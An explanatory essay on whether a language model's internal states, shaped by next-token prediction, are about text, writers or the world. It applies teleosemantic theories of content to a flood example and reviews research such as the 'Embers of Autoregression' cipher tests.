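# Does next-token prediction make a model's internal states about text or about the world?

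## What next-token training does and what its states could be about

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of text from the pieces before it. Developers make one by running a very large body of writing through an artificial neural network and adjusting the network to reduce its prediction errors. Even when the training consists entirely of text, the finished model can answer questions about rivers, treaties and medicines. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what the activity inside such a model is about. It may be about only words and their patterns, or about the people who wrote the words, or about the things in the world that those people described.

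Much of the dispute draws on teleosemantics, a family of philosophical theories developed for animals and people. On these theories, the content of an internal state depends on the function for which evolution or learning selected the state, or selected the mechanism that makes or uses it. In a language model, training does the selecting, so an answer has to start from what training does.

### Predicting the next token

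A model works on tokens, which are whole words, parts of words such as "-ing", and punctuation marks, all from a fixed vocabulary. Given a run of tokens, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, called the predicted distribution. The softmax function does this conversion by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. *Large Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), gives an example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

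The training text already contains the right answer, namely the token that actually followed, so nobody has to label anything. The loss, which measures how badly the model did, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token:

L = −ln p(next token | all the tokens before it)

If "all" came next, the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If "that" came next, the loss is about 2.53. The loss rises steeply as the probability shrinks. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 20* (2025) lists logarithms that correspond to a loss of about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and about 4.61 for a probability of 0.01. The probabilities of the other tokens affect the loss only through how much probability they leave for the token that came next.

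Training lowers this loss by gradient descent. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, often billions of numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. For each weight, the training program calculates how a slight increase would change the loss, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

If "all" came next in the four-word example, the slope of the loss with respect to each score would be −0.56 for "all" (its probability minus one) and 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 for the others. Subtracting half of each slope from its score raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.54 and lowers the loss from 0.82 to 0.61. In a real model the scores depend on the weights, so the program works backward through the network to find the loss's slope with respect to each weight, then adjusts the weights instead. It repeats this over billions or trillions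 of tokens, averaging the loss over many positions at a time. The model always predicts from the true preceding text, even if its own earlier guesses were wrong.

Many things can help a model lower its loss. Jurafsky and Martin list sentences whose last word a model might have to predict. "The square root of 4 is" calls for arithmetic, and "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" calls for a fact about literary history. If "he" often follows "The professor said that" in the training text, a model might also learn a bias and associate professors only with men.

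This first and largest stage of training is called pre-training. Developers usually then train the model further, which is called fine-tuning. In instruction tuning, they train it on example instructions, each with a suitable response. In preference tuning, people compare pairs of responses, and the training makes the kind they prefer more probable. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which the RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* lists as a separate stage, developers train the model on questions whose answers a program can check. Whether fine-tuning changes what a model's states are about is a separate question from what they are about after pre-training.

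### States, probes and interventions

When a model processes a text, each token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers, and successive layers of the network revise that vector using the tokens before it. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the layers can add information about "class" to the vector for "it". A state is a pattern of activity in the network, and researchers often treat it as a vector or as a direction in the space of possible vectors. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the model computes new states for each text. Training therefore shapes states indirectly, by changing the weights that produce and use them.

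A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given property from a model's states. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025), researchers gave multiple-choice questions to Llama 3.1 8B, a 32-layer model from Meta, and had it write out its reasoning before answering. They recorded the output of layer 18 at the last token of the question, before the model wrote anything, and trained linear probes on it to predict the model's eventual answer. The probes did better than chance on every dataset, so the state already carried some information about the answer at that point.

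A successful probe does not show whether the model uses the information the probe found. To test that, researchers carry out an intervention, in which they change a state directly and observe how the output changes. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use subject-verb agreement to explain how the two methods work together. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is", although the nearer noun is singular. A probe can test whether a state carries the information that the subject is plural, and an intervention can then erase that information while leaving the rest intact. Lasri and colleagues ran an experiment of this type in 2022 and found that the erasure impaired agreement, which is strong evidence that the model relied on the information.

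### Content and the possibility of error

Neither method shows by itself that a state is about anything. A model's states may correspond neatly to a situation outside the model that the model does not represent. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that models with different architectures can have similar internal geometry while responding to different properties of the input.

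The experiments don't provide a standard of correctness. A state's content is what the state is about, and it determines when the state is correct or mistaken. The sentence "Elvis Presley once visited Paris", an example from Papineau (2016), *Teleosemantics*, is true if Elvis went to Paris and false otherwise, and so is the belief that he went. Papineau argues that some states must be about things without an interpreter. If the sentence gets its meaning from the people who understand it, their thoughts need content too, and if further thoughts had to interpret those thoughts, the explanation would never end. This matters for language models because a person can easily interpret a vector as meaning "flood", but that interpretation doesn't make the vector about floods.

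Causation can't replace the interpreter on its own, because if a state is about whatever causes it, the state can never be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who sees crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. The paper caused the state, so on the causal proposal the state was about cats or crumpled paper all along, and the person made no mistake. Any other error would likewise become a correct report of something broader. A state that could never be wrong would not represent anything. It would be like smoke, which carries information about fire because fire causes it, but cannot misrepresent fire.

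### Function and selection

Teleosemantic theories use the idea of function to explain how a representation can be wrong. A heart both pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because pumping is how past hearts helped their owners survive, and this explains why hearts exist today. A heart that has stopped still has that function, which is why it counts as malfunctioning.

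Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, apply the same reasoning to neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges. Evolution selected these neurons for detecting edges, which they can do because real edges cause them to fire. When they fire in response to the Kanizsa triangle, a figure in which people see sides that aren't drawn, they misrepresent the figure as having edges there.

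Mistakes may even outnumber successes. Vervet monkeys have a separate alarm call for eagles, and monkeys that hear it look up. Papineau imagines, without claiming it is true, that clouds and aeroplanes set off the great majority of these calls. He argues that the call would still mean "eagle", because looking up helped the monkeys only when there was an eagle.

It is less settled whether learning can fix functions the way evolution does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers have appealed to learning, conditioning or the selection of connections in the brain, but there is no agreement on which processes can fix functions. Gradient descent fits awkwardly because nothing in it reproduces or dies; it repeatedly adjusts one set of weights to lower the loss. Coelho Mollo and Millière nevertheless count training as selection through learning, which stabilises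 the roles of a model's states. Any teleosemantic argument from training to content needs the premise that training can fix functions through selection, whatever content it assigns to those states.

If a state has a function, researchers can look for mistakes. When a model wrongly continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are", Millière and Buckner suggest checking whether a probe reads "plural" from the state. If it does, researchers can push the state towards "singular" without changing the rest of it. If the model then prefers "is", they have some evidence that a mistaken state caused the wrong verb. It is easy to agree on what counts as a mistake here, because the number of the subject is a fact about the sentence, but the standard is disputed for a sentence about a river.

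### The flood and the three candidates

A river floods. A reporter sees the water, believes the river has flooded, and writes "The river has flooded". Software splits the sentence into tokens, which cause a state in a language model. Suppose this state regularly occurs after such sentences, and an intervention has shown that it makes words like "evacuated" more probable later in the passage. The state's target, meaning what training selected it to track, could lie at any of three places in this causal chain.

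The nearest target is the text, meaning the tokens and the patterns that connect them with other tokens. If text is the target, the state is correct when the passage is of the kind that affirms a flood and that other flood words tend to follow, and mistaken otherwise, even if there is a real flood.

Further back, the state could be about the writer, in which case it is correct when the reporter believes that the river has flooded. Its correctness could instead depend on other facts about her, such as what she saw or what she wanted her readers to think, but her belief gives the simplest test.

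The possible target furthest from the text is the world, in this case the river. If the state is about the river, it is correct when the river has flooded, whatever anyone believed or wrote about it.

While the reporter is honest and well informed and the model processes her sentence properly, the three answers give the same verdict. They come apart when a link in the chain fails. In each of the following cases the state comes on:

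| What happens | Text is the target | Writer is the target | World is the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no flood. The reporter sees water from a burst main, takes it for the river and writes "The river has flooded". | correct | correct | mistaken |
| There is no flood. The reporter knows this and writes "The river has flooded" anyway. | correct | mistaken | mistaken |
| There is a flood. The reporter has missed it and writes "The river has not flooded", and the word "not" fails to affect the state. | mistaken | mistaken | correct |

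The verdict on the lie assumes that the relevant fact about the reporter is what she believes. A state that tracked what she wanted readers to think would be correct. In the last case, a state about the river is right only by luck, because two failures cancel out.

On a teleosemantic theory, a model's whole history of selection, rather than any single report, determines what its internal states are about. That history includes many sentences about floods, from true reports, false reports, forecasts and novels. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's general description, people who deal with the world produce the text, and the model becomes another link in the chain that passes information along. The existence of that chain doesn't determine whether a state is about the flood, the text or something else along the chain.

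Neither the training loss nor a model's correct answers settle what its states are about. The loss is defined only over tokens, but this doesn't show that a model can do nothing except predict tokens. Millière and Buckner call that inference the redescription fallacy, because it confuses the objective that shaped a system with a complete description of what the system does. Good answers about rivers don't prove that a model's states are about rivers either, because, as they also point out, a model can succeed on a test by exploiting shallow regularities in the data.

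The question is then whether next-token prediction selects a model's states to track text, writers or the world. Part of this question is the distality problem, which philosophers already knew from animal perception. The problem is to explain why a state should be about a distant cause, such as a flood, rather than a nearer one on the same causal chain, such as a string of tokens.

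## How theories of content choose between near and distant causes

When a worm crawls past a toad, light from the worm forms a worm-shaped image on the toad's retina. The image sets off a signal in the optic nerve, and the signal makes a group of cells in the midbrain, the T5(2) cells, fire. Most people would say the firing is about the worm, and a teleosemantic theory has to explain why it isn't about the image.

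Selection alone doesn't settle whether the toad's cells represent worms or worm-shaped images. Toads that responded to worms ate better, so evolution selected the mechanism behind the cells for responding to worms. But the mechanism has always done this by responding to worm-shaped images, and evolution selected it for that too. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, accepts that it has both functions and asks what could rule out the image as part of what the cells represent. The answer affects what counts as an error. If an experimenter shone a worm-shaped patch of light into a toad's eye with no object in front of it, the cells' firing would be a mistake if it were about worms but correct if it were about images.

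Philosophers also argue about which property of the worm the cells represent. Karen Neander says the cells represent a small, elongated object moving parallel to its longest axis, while others prefer "worm" or "edible snack". Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, explains that a piece of cardboard with the right shape and movement would set the cells off and that food without that shape and movement would not, which favours Neander. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, calls this problem vertical indeterminacy, and calls the problem of whether the cells represent the worm or its image horizontal indeterminacy. For a language model, the vertical problem is whether a state is about a flood, high water or danger. The distality problem is the horizontal one, whether the state is about the river, the reporter or the sentence.

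Correlation is a poor guide for choosing between near and distant causes, because it tends to favour near ones. Some theories hold that a state is about whatever it correlates with most strongly. Artiga and Sebastián argue in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that these theories pick out causes that are too near. In an invented example, a passing worm forms a worm-shaped image 80% of the time, such an image makes the cells fire 99% of the time, and nothing else makes them fire. The cells then fire for 99% of images but only about 79% of worms. Each further link in the causal chain can weaken the correlation, so a theory on which the state is about the worm needs another rule.

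### Several routes to one state

Fred Dretske developed his rule after considering some ocean bacteria for which he thought the choice between near and distant causes had no answer. The bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them towards magnetic north and so down into low-oxygen sediment, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske could not count this as a clear mistake. The magnets wrongly indicate low-oxygen sediment but correctly indicate the local magnetic field, and the bacteria have no other way to detect the sediment that would favour either description.

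The case for the distant cause is stronger when a creature has several ways to detect the same thing. Suppose a kangaroo rat can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, and either is enough to produce the same state in its brain. The state can't be about the sight or the sound in particular, because each produces it equally well. Both come from the snake, so the snake seems the natural choice. Dretske allowed that a single sense could also provide several ways to detect something, by picking up different signs of it.

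The disjunction objection is that the state could be about "the sight of a snake or the sound of a snake". This combined condition covers every occasion on which the snake produces the state, yet it involves only what reaches the rat's eyes and ears. The same objection applies to the toad, whose cells could be about "image 1 or image 2 or image 3", and so on through every image that makes them fire. Adding more routes from the object to the state doesn't answer the objection, because each new route can be added to the list.

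Dretske replied that some animals can keep adding to the list. If the rat learns that a certain smell goes with rattlesnakes, the smell starts to trigger the state too, and other signs may follow. "Snake" therefore describes what the state is about throughout the rat's life, while no fixed list does. One could object that the list is still finite at any given moment, so the state might have one content for the moment and another that lasts. Garson thinks Dretske invited this objection by speaking of contents that vary over time. In Garson's version, content follows function, and the mechanism's function is to respond to whatever signs learning attaches to the state. No mechanism in the species has the function of responding to any particular list, so the list isn't the content even for a moment.

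The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Dretske's learning requirement seems to rule out misrepresentation by innate sensory systems, and reports that he later appeared to drop learning as a general condition. That leaves him without an explanation of how innate perception represents distant things.

### Means, ends and constancy

Neander's rule depends on an asymmetry between means and ends. Evolution selected the toad's visual system for responding to worm-shaped images as a means of responding to worms, not the reverse. When a system has both functions, the state is about the end (worms) rather than the means (images). The rule works for innate states and doesn't need several routes.

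Garson describes the same rule in terms of information: the image carries information about the worm, but the worm doesn't carry information about the image. The notion of information has to be a causal one for this to work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* give a weaker, purely statistical notion, on which p carries information about q whenever

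P(q | p) ≠ P(q)

Since P(q | p) equals P(p and q) divided by P(p), the condition P(q | p) ≠ P(q) is equivalent to P(p and q) ≠ P(p) × P(q). Swapping p and q doesn't change the second inequality, so in this sense a worm carries information about the image whenever the image carries information about the worm. The asymmetry comes from the direction of causation, which runs from worms to images.

Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, argues that Neander's theory fails to assign the right distal contents. He imagines an insect that turns red whenever it eats potassium, and toads that need potassium and snap at the insects only when they are red. The toads respond to potassium by responding to red, so Neander's rule implies that their perceptual state is about a potassium-rich snack. But Neander holds that perception represents surface properties such as colour, not hidden ones such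 as nutrients. She could revise the rule or accept that perceptual states can be about hidden properties.

Schulte's own rule uses constancy mechanisms, which track a stable feature of an object while the sensory input changes. A worm-like object one centimetre tall makes an image 2° high on the toad's retina from a distance and 32° high from very close. The cells fire in both cases. The object is present every time they normally fire, but no single type of image is, so by this rule the cells are about the object.

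The disjunction objection still applies when there is a constancy mechanism, because "an image of 2° or 3° or 4°" is also present every time. Schulte therefore adds a naturalness condition, under which a state is about the least disjunctive of its normal causes. If several causes are equally natural, an immediacy condition makes the state about the nearest one. For the imaginary insects, red and potassium are equally natural causes, but red is nearer, so their state is about red.

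Balthazar points out that the constancy must have been used in the past. If a species had evolved in unvarying light, an object of a given colour might always have sent the same light to the eye. Even if the species' visual system could cope with other lighting, the same light would have been reaching the eye every time the state helped, just as the object was present every time. Balthazar thinks Schulte could either fix this problem or accept it.

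His more serious objection concerns how vision recovers colour. The light reaching the eye equals the light falling on a surface, multiplied by the share the surface reflects and the share the air in between lets through. In clear air, a white sheet that reflects 90% of 10 units of light sends back 9 units, and so does a grey card that reflects 18% of 50 units, so the visual system has to separate the surface from the lighting. Balthazar argues that even when it succeeds, some pattern of stimulation near the eye is present every time, and that the chemistry of colour prevents the naturalness condition from ruling that pattern out.

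Garson makes three other objections. First, as far as he can tell, constancy mechanisms work within a single sense, so they are a special case of the several routes Dretske describes, and Schulte gives no separate argument for restricting the rule to them. Second, Garson calls the naturalness condition ad hoc because it rules out lists by stipulation, whereas Dretske only observes that some animals can learn. Third, he says the immediacy condition solves the wrong problem. Red and potassium are both properties of one insect, so choosing between them is a vertical question. He would keep Neander's general theory and use Dretske's rule within it.

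Garson considers the defence that Schulte restricted his theory because he set out to explain only perception. He answers that a more general theory is better if it is otherwise as good. In *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, Schulte (2022) replies that Garson's criticisms fail and that his alternative isn't viable, because it faces an "empirical problem" and a "problem of changing response functions". Garson's alternative does depend on the empirical assumption that perceptual states can keep acquiring new triggers. It also requires the mechanism's function to stay the same as the list of triggers grows. If each new trigger gave the mechanism a new function, its function at any moment would be to respond to exactly the triggers acquired so far, and the list would again be a candidate for the content.

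### What the user of the state needs

Ruth Millikan instead determines what a state is about by looking at the part of the system that uses it. In a frog, the visual system produces a signal and the prey-catching system responds by flicking out the tongue. An explanation of how this response fed past frogs has to mention the food where the tongue went, but not the light or the retinal image, so the signal is about food. Artiga gives the example of dragonflies, whose target-detecting neurons guide a pursuit that succeeds about 95% of the time. An explanation of how the dragonfly's motor system catches mosquitoes needn't mention the light on its eye.

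On Millikan's behalf, Artiga takes the neurons' firing as given and asks what else had to be true for the dragonfly's chase to succeed. A mosquito had to be there. Without the light, the neurons wouldn't have fired and the dragonfly wouldn't have given chase, but the light mattered only because it produced the firing, so it isn't a further condition.

Critics object that this rule can pick out something too distant. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, which enjoy seeing red and climb a hill every morning to look at red things. The climb keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and evolution favoured the brain state that red produces in them only for this reason. On Millikan's rule, the state is about a place free of snorf, although a kimu might never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. According to the Stanford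 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan accepts this result. She separates what causes a state from what it represents. For example, she thinks a tortoise can represent food, even though the food's being nutritious doesn't cause the tortoise to see anything.

Nicholas Shea's theory also starts from success but doesn't need a sharp line between the part that produces a state and the part that uses it. This helps when applying the theory to brains, where the same region may do both. Shea begins with outcomes that a system produces robustly, meaning in response to various inputs and under various conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes fails this test, but one that also responds to light barely passes. Natural selection, learning or a contribution to the system's own survival must also have stabilised the outcome. A state is about a particular thing if its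 correlation with that thing helps to explain how the system achieved the outcome. For the toad, the outcome is a meal. An image without a worm gives the toad nothing to eat, so the state's correlation with worms, rather than with the image, explains how the toad gets its meal.

In his reply to reviewers, *Representation in Cognitive Science – Replies*, Shea reports two objections from Frances Egan, who reviewed his 2018 book, *Representation in Cognitive Science*. She argues that his account contains a pragmatic element he hasn't recognised, and that it leaves contents with no explanatory role. Applied to the choice between near and distant causes, the first objection is that someone must choose whether to describe the outcome as a snap in the right direction or as a meal, and the choice could affect the content. A defender of Shea can reply that history determines what was stabilised, regardless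 of who describes it. Shea also argues in detail that contents explain why a system succeeds or fails.

### The rules applied to the flood

The works above apply their rules to animals. The right-hand column of the table extends each rule to the state that occurs in a language model after sentences such as "The river has flooded". The works themselves do not make these extensions, which assume that training can give a state a function.

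| Rule | Published verdict or example | Extension to the flood chain |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske, and Garson's version: several routes plus learning | An animal that can keep learning new signs of a thing represents that thing | No particular wording; the writer's belief and the flood tie |
| Neander: the end, not the means | A toad represents a small elongated moving object, not an image | The flood, if training selected responses to floods; perhaps causes beyond it |
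| Schulte: constancy, naturalness and immediacy | A toad represents the object and not any of its images | The writer's belief, or the text if "affirms a flood" is a natural property |
| Millikan: what the user needs | A frog represents food | The text, specifically the words still to come |
| Shea: what explains a stabilised outcome | A plant that closes its flowers for one kind of trigger lacks a robust outcome | The text, if the outcome is a good prediction |

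Under Dretske's rule, the state isn't about any particular wording, because "The river burst its banks" and "Water is over the levee" can lead to the same state as the reporter's sentence. The state could still be about a list of wordings, because the vocabulary and the amount of text the model can take in at once are both limited, which makes the number of possible passages finite. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible passages of 1,000 tokens. The learning condition only partly helps to rule out such a list. Training keeps attaching new wordings to the state, but the weights stop changing when training ends. A writer can still set up a new sign within a passage, such as by announcing that "code blue" will mean a flood. Garson's reply also applies, because training never selected the model for responding to a particular list.

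Neander's asymmetry favors the more distant cause as the content. The model responds to the belief behind the words by responding to the words, and it responds to the flood by responding to the belief. This depends on her first condition, that training selected the model for responding to floods and not only to words. If it did, the rule may also favor causes more distant than the flood. Heavy rain caused the flood, so the model might be responding to rain by responding to the flood. One could object that rain without a flood doesn't produce the state, but that objection would also exclude the flood, since a flood that nobody reports doesn't produce the state either.

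Schulte limits his rule to perception, so it does not strictly apply to a language model. If the model's handling of paraphrases counts as a kind of constancy, the naturalness condition excludes the list of wordings, and the immediacy condition then selects the writer's belief over the flood because the belief is nearer. Garson's complaint about immediacy has less force here than it did for the insects. Choosing between a belief and a flood really is a distality problem, because they are not two properties of one object. The result also depends on whether affirming a flood is a natural property of a passage or only a label for a long list of wordings. If it is a natural property, it is nearer than the belief, and the state is about the text. This resembles Balthazar's objection, since in both cases something near the system is present throughout.

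On Millikan's rule, the users of the state are later layers of the network, which turn it into probabilities for the next token. When these layers rely on the state, they predict well if words about flooding follow in the passage. A real flood often explains why such words follow, since floods lead to evacuations and reporters write about them. But the same prediction can succeed in a novel, where there is no real flood. The simplest explanation of the layers' success therefore involves only the words, and the case that the state is about text starts from this explanation. The words haven't appeared yet when the state forms, so they can't have caused it, but Millikan doesn't require a state's content to cause it.

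Shea's rule gives the same answer if the stabilised outcome is assigning high probability to the next token, but it could give a different one if the outcome is telling people about rivers. He also allows functions that come from design, so a developer who built a model to inform people might supply that outcome even if pre-training did not. Egan's worry about who chooses the description is more serious here than it was for the toad.

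### A belief that many writers share

The tie under Dretske's rule comes from the shape of the causal chain. In the kangaroo rat, the routes separate at the snake and meet again only in the brain:

snake → sight, sound or smell → the rat's state

In the flood chain they meet twice. Suppose one writer sees the water from a bridge, another reads a river gauge and a third gets a telephone call from a neighbour. Each comes to believe that the river has flooded, and each describes it in different words:

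flood → bridge, gauge or telephone → belief that the river has flooded → various wordings → the model's state

Every route that starts at the flood also passes through someone's belief that there has been a flood. The argument that rules out the individual wordings therefore leaves two candidates, the flood and the belief. Learning new wordings doesn't decide between them, because a new wording for floods normally also comes from someone who believes there has been one.

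Dretske's rule concerns kinds of thing, so it doesn't matter that the flood is a single event while the belief is three beliefs in three heads. The snakes in a rat's life are also many, and "someone believes that a river has flooded" is a kind in the same way as "a river has flooded". The belief can also meet the several-routes condition without a flood. If a whole town wrongly believes that the river has flooded, hundreds of people may write about it in hundreds of ways, all of which can produce the same state in the model.

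Breaking the tie between the flood and the writer's belief in it requires passages where one is present without the other. An automatic gauge can issue a bulletin about a real flood before anyone believes there is one, while an honestly mistaken writer can report a flood that never happened. How many such passages there are depends on the training text. For example, suppose ten passages produce the state: six true reports by people who believe them, one automatic bulletin about a real flood, one honest mistake, one lie and one scene from a novel. Seven of these cases involve a real flood and seven involve a writer who believes there was one. All ten passages contain text that affirms a flood.

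Someone who thinks the state represents the flood can reply that it doesn't matter how often the state occurs without one. Papineau argues this way about the monkeys' eagle calls, because false alarms never helped the monkeys. The passage from the novel differs from a false alarm because the state helps the model predict the next words there as well as it does in a true report.

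## The view that the states are about text

People who hold that the states are about text can easily explain why the flood state is as useful in a novel as in a true report. The loss depends only on tokens, so whether a river really flooded doesn't affect it.

A false statement that people often write therefore does better in training than a true one that they seldom write. Suppose the training text completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney" 60% of the time and with the correct answer, "Canberra", 40% of the time. A model that gives the two names those same probabilities has an average loss of

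−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.67

A model that gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.1 has an average loss of about 1.42. Gradient descent would push this more truthful model away from the right answer.

### The octopus on the telegraph cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. A super-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and gradually learns which signals tend to occur in which contexts. One day it breaks the cable and starts answering one of the islanders in place of the other. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives the example of a message about coconuts. The octopus may reply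 sensibly, but it has never encountered coconuts and seems to have no way of connecting the signal to them. Bender and Koller argue that a model trained only on text is in the same position.

Strictly, they were asking whether such a system understands English, not what its internal states are about. Williams thinks the same difficulty arises for both questions. He also notes that the story is most persuasive to people who already believe that content about the world can come only from causal or informational links to it. Even then, one could reply that the octopus has an indirect link, because its states correlate with the word "coconut", which correlates with coconuts. Williams considers this link weak because people often talk about things that are absent, past, future or imaginary.

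On a teleosemantic theory, the octopus's isolation doesn't settle whether its states are about the world. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) explains that Coelho Mollo and Millière require a state to carry information about the world, though not through direct contact, and to have a history of selection that gives it the function of carrying that information. Bender and Koller's story leaves out the history of selection, because it describes what the octopus learned but not what kept some of its habits in place and eliminated others.

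### Warsaw and Kraków

Williams follows Shea in holding that a system's task depends on the outcomes that its history stabilised, so for language models he asks which outcomes pre-training stabilises.

Probable continuations tend to be true, at least in a large and reasonably accurate body of text. But Williams argues that only probability explains how the weights change in pre-training. Pre-training does not select against a false or incoherent continuation if it is the most likely one. It therefore stabilises a disposition to produce probable continuations, and producing them is the task of a model with no other training. He thinks fine-tuning on human ratings can add tasks that involve truth.

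To show that the two standards can give different results, he imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. The news spreads slowly, and for a while most people still complete "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". A model trained before the move does the same. It now fails if its task is to name the capital, but it still succeeds if its task is to produce the most likely next token.

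Williams ends the story before the news has spread. If the story continues until writers switch to "Kraków", the model's answer no longer matches what people write, though it still matches the text used in training. Defenders of the text view then have to choose which of these two bodies of text the states are about.

| Stage | Standard: the real capital | Standard: what people now write | Standard: the training text |
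|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | success | success | success |
| After the move, before the news spreads | failure | success | success |
| After writers switch to "Kraków" | failure | failure | success |

The history of selection suggests that the states are about the training text, since no later text affected the weights. But almost every long passage a model is given in use is new, so the training text contains no count of what followed it. A standard for new passages therefore has to say which continuation would be likely. The obvious standard is what people would write, but that refers to the writers as well as the text. A defender of the text view can reply that the regularities of the training text extend to new passages without any reference to writers, as a pattern in a series of numbers extends to the next number. Many different patterns fit any series, though, so the defender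 has to say which one training selected the model to follow.

### States as records of word statistics

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, applies the text view directly to internal states. It argues that current models have serious and neglected difficulty meeting the teleosemantic requirement of a selection history. It concludes that the activation vectors and features of pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics, which measure how often words appear together, and that fine-tuning redirects representation towards human beliefs. The paper also holds that a system can have abilities relevant to the world, including understanding, without states directed at the world, so it doesn't infer that the models are incompetent.

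The thesis fits some older and simpler systems very well. A common way to represent a word was once to count its neighbours, so that one number in the vector for "dog" might record how often "dog" occurred with "bark". Word2vec, introduced in 2013, instead trained a small network to predict missing words and used its weights as the vectors. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, cites a proof by Levy and Goldberg that one version of Word2vec was still summarising a table of word associations. The entries in the table measure pointwise mutual information:

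PMI(w, c) = ln [ P(w and c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ]

Suppose one passage in 1,000 contains "flood", one in 1,000 contains "evacuated" and one in 10,000 contains both. If the words were unrelated, only one passage in a million would contain both, so they occur together 100 times as often as they would by chance. Their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of that ratio, ln 100, or about 4.6. Word2vec finds low-dimensional vectors whose dot products approximate the PMI values of all word pairs.

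A modern language model revises each vector according to the surrounding words, so its states can't be records of pairs alone. The states after "The river has flooded" and "The river has not flooded" should differ, although nearly all the words are the same. Grindrod still places these models in the same tradition, because the context used to revise a vector also enters the model only as facts about the distribution of words. For such a model, the relevant statistic is the probability of a token given everything before it.

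Grindrod doesn't think the training task is enough to show that a model is insensitive to meaning. Vectors learned by predicting words have worked very well for translation, judging the sentiment of a text and many other tasks that depend on meaning, and the claim that a word's distribution can represent its meaning is stronger than the claim that distributions help to produce plausible text. Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, explains the same success differently. Where people place words correlates strongly with what they mean by them, so a system that tracks only placement will produce text that looks meaningful. She thinks statistics about words best explain how systems optimised to predict text work. Grindrod and Titus both expect good performance on tasks that depend on meaning, so such performance isn't evidence for one view over the other.

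Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, doubts that teleosemantics should be used to give these systems content about the world. The theory gained its credibility from cases of animals without language, which evolution selected for feeding and fleeing, whereas training selects language models for producing adequate language. Any connection to the world in that training history derives from the people who rate the outputs. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, reaches a related conclusion about whole models, which is that they represent, in the way scientific models do, a class of appropriate linguistic production that their makers construct. A whole model could represent this class even if some of its states were about rivers, so the conclusion is compatible with more than one view of the states.

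### Ciphers and probable sentences

If pre-training shaped models to produce probable text, the effect might show up even in tasks where probability is irrelevant. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted this in *Embers of Autoregression*, reasoning about models as biologists do about animals. Clark's nutcrackers, birds that store thousands of seeds, do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend much less on stored seeds. Language models had to predict the next word of Internet text, so McCoy and colleagues expected them to be more accurate when the right answer was probable text.

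One test used shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet, so each coded message has exactly one correct decoding. The researchers took sentences from a news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced some of the words to make the sentences less probable, as in "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", then shuffled the words to make them less probable still. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. It also reversed lists of words correctly 97% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 53% of the time when it wasn't.

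Bayes' rule explains why this might happen:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

For a cipher, P(input | output) should be zero for every sentence except the right one, so P(output), the general probability of the sentence, shouldn't matter. But a model's grasp of the cipher is imperfect. Suppose it gives the coded message a probability of 0.6 under the correct decoding and 0.2 under a wrong one. If the wrong sentence is ten times as common, multiplying the two probabilities gives it a relative score of 2.0, against 0.6 for the correct one, and the model should favour the wrong answer. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models should behave as if they carried out this calculation. They argue that improbable answers are harder for models, not that models can't do the tasks.

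GPT-4 had already had some fine-tuning, and later models had much more training aimed at reasoning. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested a preview version of o1, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Its accuracy on the ciphers still rose from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable, and it tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable. Earlier models had also done much worse on rare versions of a task than on common ones. This gap mostly disappeared in o1 but returned on harder problems, such as sorting words that all begin with the same letter into reverse alphabetical order.

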